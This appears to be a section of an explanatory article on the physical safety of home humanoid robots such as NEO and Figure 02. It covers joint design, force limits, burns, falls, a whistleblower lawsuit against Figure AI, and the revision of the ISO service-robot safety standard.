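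NEO's hands use this arrangement, with motors in the forearm pulling artificial tendons that run through the wrist. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) gives gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, compared with 100:1 to 200:1 in other common robot hands, and describes every joint as fully back-drivable, meaning a person can push it backwards against its motor. The company's videos show the fingers giving way when someone hits them with a hammer or shuts them in a drawer. These ratios are for the hand, though, and the force of a swinging arm depends more on its elbow and shoulder.

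Making a robot lighter also raises its safe speed less than one might expect. Under the spring formula for factory arms, an arm with an effective mass of 15 kilograms may touch a face at up to 0.13 metres per second, and a hand with an effective mass of 1 kilogram at up to 0.26. At NEO's top hand speed of 8 metres per second, the formula gives a force of about 2,000 newtons for the 1-kilogram hand. Padding would reduce this force, and 1X may never allow such speeds near people, but only a speed limit can make the contact gentle.

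When the power fails, an arm with back-drivable joints drops its load because the joints move freely, whereas friction in a highly geared arm often helps to hold the load in place. Brakes would hold the load but, as on a factory arm, could also keep a person trapped.

### Springs in the joints

Engineers can also soften a collision by putting a spring between the gears and the arm, a design called a series elastic joint. When the arm hits someone, the spring bends, so the person at first feels the light arm but not the inertia of the motor behind the gears. The bending also gives the controller a direct measurement of force.

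The spring makes the arm less precise. Suppose a half-metre arm has a joint spring with a stiffness of 300 newton-metres per radian, and the robot picks up a 5-kilogram pot. The joint bends by about 0.08 radians, and the pot sinks 4 centimetres. The controller can correct for that once the pot is still, but after any sudden movement the pot tends to bob up and down about twice a second, which is a problem if it is full of liquid. Rethink's springy robots had a milder form of this problem in factories.

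A bent spring stores energy, in this case about 1 joule:

$$\frac{(\text{turning force})^2}{2 \times \text{stiffness}} = \frac{24.5^2}{2 \times 300} \approx 1.0.$$

If the handle slips out of the robot's grip, that energy goes into the empty arm. An arm with an effective mass of 1 kilogram would fly up at as much as 1.4 metres per second, more than five times the speed allowed for contact with a face. The controller might damp the movement, but only after the arm had started to move.

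A variable-stiffness joint has an extra mechanism that tightens or loosens the spring, so the joint can be soft while the arm moves fast and stiff while it does something delicate at low speed. This recovers much of the precision but adds weight and more parts that can fail. It also loses some of the spring's simplicity because, unlike a permanently soft joint, it is soft in a collision only if the controller has already chosen the right setting.

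### What a harmless hand can lift

To lift a load, a hand has to push upwards with a force equal to the load's weight, and the same motors can push just as hard against a person. A hand limited to 140 newtons can therefore hold at most

$$\frac{140}{9.8} \approx 14 \text{ kilograms}.$$

If the arm itself weighs the equivalent of 2 kilograms at the hand, 12 kilograms remain for the load. The loads below are rough examples:

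| Job | Load (kg) | Force needed (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a full pan | 3 | 29 |
| Carrying a basket of wet laundry | 10 | 98 |
| Lifting a packed suitcase | 20 | 196 |
| Helping an 80 kg adult to stand, by taking 30% of their weight | 24 | 235 |

A robot within the limit could therefore do most of the cooking and laundry. Using both hands nearly doubles what it can lift, but it would also double the force on a person's chest if both hands pressed there.

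Leverage makes the limit tighter, because the same turning force from a joint's motor pushes harder when the hand is closer to the joint. An arm that can hold 140 newtons at 60 centimetres from its shoulder can push with 420 newtons at 20 centimetres. If the motor were weak enough to keep the push at 20 centimetres to 140 newtons, the outstretched arm could hold only 47 newtons, or 4.8 kilograms. The arm itself takes up 2 kilograms of that, so the robot could not quite hold the pan.

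Factory cobots solve this by using stronger motors and a controller that limits the force in every position. The robot still does not need to recognise anything, but its motors are strong enough to hurt someone if the controller fails.

Some designers would let the robot use more force on a suitcase than on a person. That would make the robot much more useful, but it would have to identify which of the two it was touching. A child could also be behind the suitcase, and the force would pass through it to the child.

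The people most likely to be at home all day are children and frail people, for whom even 140 newtons may be too much.

### Who could push the robot away

A person who can overpower a robot has a form of protection that doesn't depend on its software. Weight matters here as much as muscle. Someone standing on a floor can push sideways steadily only until their feet slip, which happens at a force of about

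$$F = \mu m g,$$

where $m$ is the person's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ describes the grip of the floor. The same limit applies to a robot. With $\mu = 0.5$, a fairly ordinary grip, the results are:

| Who or what is pushing | Mass (kg) | Greatest steady push (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Child of about five | 18 | 88 |
| NEO | 30 | 147 |
| Figure 02 | 70 | 343 |
| Adult | 75 | 368 |

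Because NEO is so light, it could hardly push harder than ISO's sustained limit for the chest unless it braced itself against a wall, and most adults could push it back. An adult would be about evenly matched with Figure 02, but a five-year-old could not hold off either robot.

These are upper limits, and many people cannot push as hard as their weight would allow. American accessibility rules limit the force needed to open an inside door to 22 newtons, so that people with little strength can use it. If someone who could push only that hard had to be able to hold off a robot, the robot could lift about 2 kilograms. Measuring how hard the people in a particular home can push would give a better figure than either of these, but the limit would still depend on the weakest person.

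A robot can squeeze a child's wrist even if its feet have no grip on the floor, because its fingers press on the wrist from opposite sides. According to 1X, each of NEO's fingers can press with up to 45 newtons. Back-drivable fingers should open if someone pulls hard enough, though this could be harder for a small child than for an adult.

To overpower a robot, a person must also be awake, free to move and aware that something is wrong, so a baby in a cot or someone asleep in a chair could not do it.

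### Harm that needs no strength

Much of the danger in a home has little to do with how hard a robot can push.

A kettle holding a litre of boiling water weighs less than 2 kilograms, so even the weakest useful robot could lift it. Water at 60 °C can cause a serious burn within a few seconds, and boiling water can do so almost instantly. If a robot tips the kettle over a child, limiting the robot's grip strength does not make the burn less severe. A weak grip might make the accident more likely, because a wet handle can slip out of it.

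A robot can cause a fire by failing to turn off a stove. Turning the knob takes little strength, and the fire may start after the robot has returned to its charger. To prevent this, the robot or the stove must detect that nobody is cooking. An automatic cut-off on the stove would be simpler, and would also work when a person forgot to turn it off.

A light robot still does damage when it falls. NEO's centre of mass is probably about 0.9 metres above the floor, so a fall releases up to

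$$30 \times 9.8 \times 0.9 \approx 265 \text{ joules}.$$

That is about nine times the energy it has at walking speed. Figure 02, at the same height, would release more than 600 joules. Padding helps, and a person would absorb only part of the energy, but a toddler might also bear the robot's weight afterwards. If half of NEO's weight rested on a child's chest, the force would be about 147 newtons, more than the sustained limit for an adult.

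A robot that runs out of power in a narrow hallway can block the way out during a fire. Most adults could drag a 30-kilogram robot aside or climb over it, but would have much more trouble with a 70-kilogram one. Someone in a wheelchair might be unable to get past a robot of either weight.

The hardest case is a robot that helps a person stand up. Halfway out of a chair, the person is leaning on the robot's arm and cannot balance without it. If the load exceeds the robot's force limit, the arm gives way as designed, and the person falls. The arm should yield to someone who is pushing the robot away, but not to someone who is holding on to it. The joint sensors measure a person's weight against the arm in both cases. A robot for this job must be strong enough to support the person if their legs fail, which takes far more than the 24 kilograms in the example. Alternatively, a hoist or motorized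 chair can do the lifting, and the robot can only bring the person a walking stick.

Making a home robot light and weak protects against dangers that come from its own force, without engineers having to foresee the circumstances in which they arise. Engineers still have to foresee situations involving hot liquids, fires and people who need support.

### The case for a stronger robot

The alternative is to give a robot enough strength for heavy jobs and rely on sensors and software to control it. Families already accept this with human carers. A carer who can lift an adult out of a bath could also break the adult's ribs, and the patient relies on the carer's judgement. A robot that could do the same work would greatly help someone who wants to stay at home. But a learned model or a safety filter would have to replace the carer's judgement, and neither can yet detect every danger in a home.

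A lawsuit against Figure AI concerns the danger of powerful robots. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Newsio (2025) reports that Gruendel had warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Figure dismissed him that September. According to the lawsuit, this was only days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints". The lawsuit also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door.

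The alleged skull-fracturing force came from tests on Figure 02, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, an article on the filing. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) adds the accusation that Figure rejected several of Gruendel's proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025). It is unclear whether a court has since ruled on either account.

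The claim about force is plausible, whatever the truth about the dismissal. A fast metal arm can produce a few thousand newtons, which can fracture a skull when concentrated on a small, hard area. Even NEO's stated head injury value is compatible with a force of around 2,500 newtons, although soft padding would spread it over a larger area. A test of maximum force shows how badly a robot could hurt someone if its controls failed, but not how often they would fail. The allegation, even if true, would therefore not settle whether Figure's robots were too dangerous to sell.

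Figure itself has moved some way towards softer robots. In October 2025, a month before the lawsuit, it introduced Figure 03, which is meant partly for homes. The robot has foam padding, and the company says it weighs 9% less than Figure 02. That would still make it about twice as heavy as NEO.

### The standard for service robots

Neither approach has a settled set of rules to meet. The current international standard for home robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. When it was published, there were no complete and internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in a collision, according to Genorma's summary of its scope. The limits for factory robots followed two years later.

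A revised edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026. An earlier draft with the same title (2024) has clauses on several of the dangers above, including the sudden release of stored energy, loss of power, falling over while carrying a load, and wrong decisions by the robot. It adds cybersecurity and sets performance requirements for safety functions. Under this draft, designers should also consider whether the standard figures for things like walking speed fit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children".

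The draft standard does not apply to robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour. NEO's stated top running speed is about 22, so 1X might have to lower it for the standard to apply. Owners would lose nothing, since a home robot doesn't need to run that fast.

In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, criticises the revision. Lee argues that safety in a home depends on how the robot and the person affect each other, and that the standard contains no binding criteria or tests for this. For example, an older person may reach for a robot's arm because it is there. The robot detects the contact and slows down, and the person, who expected it to keep moving, loses balance. Both responses are reasonable, and testing the robot alone would not have found a fault.

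The interview's introduction seems to go too far when it says that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. The 2024 draft has a section on verification for nearly every danger it lists, including the robot's own decisions, and an example of how to test braking distance. A companion document describes tests for the existing standard, though according to BSI, manufacturers choose which ones to use based on their own risk assessment. ISO can't enforce its standards, which are voluntary until a law or contract relies on them. An annex to the draft links its requirements to the new European machinery law, which regulators can enforce.

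Lee's narrower point is stronger. Someone has to decide whose walking, strength and reactions count as normal, and older adults, who are often the intended users, have no systematic part in the groups that write the standard. A force limit that suits a healthy 40-year-old could injure a frail 85-year-old, but a robot weak enough to be safe for the older person could not help the younger one move a sofa.

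Lee also rejects the usual remedy of limiting the conditions in which a robot may operate. Of children, pets, visitors and clutter in a home, Lee writes, "Those are the baseline." A robot approved only for tidy rooms and healthy adults would be of little use to the people who most need help. This is true of a robot that does everything, but a household can still restrict individual jobs. A robot could fold laundry at any time but cook only when no child is in the kitchen, provided that a person or a system reliably checks.

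China has approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in 2027, according to 家电网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). They cover what humanoids should be able to do and how to keep them safe, both in factories and in homes where they may look after older people.
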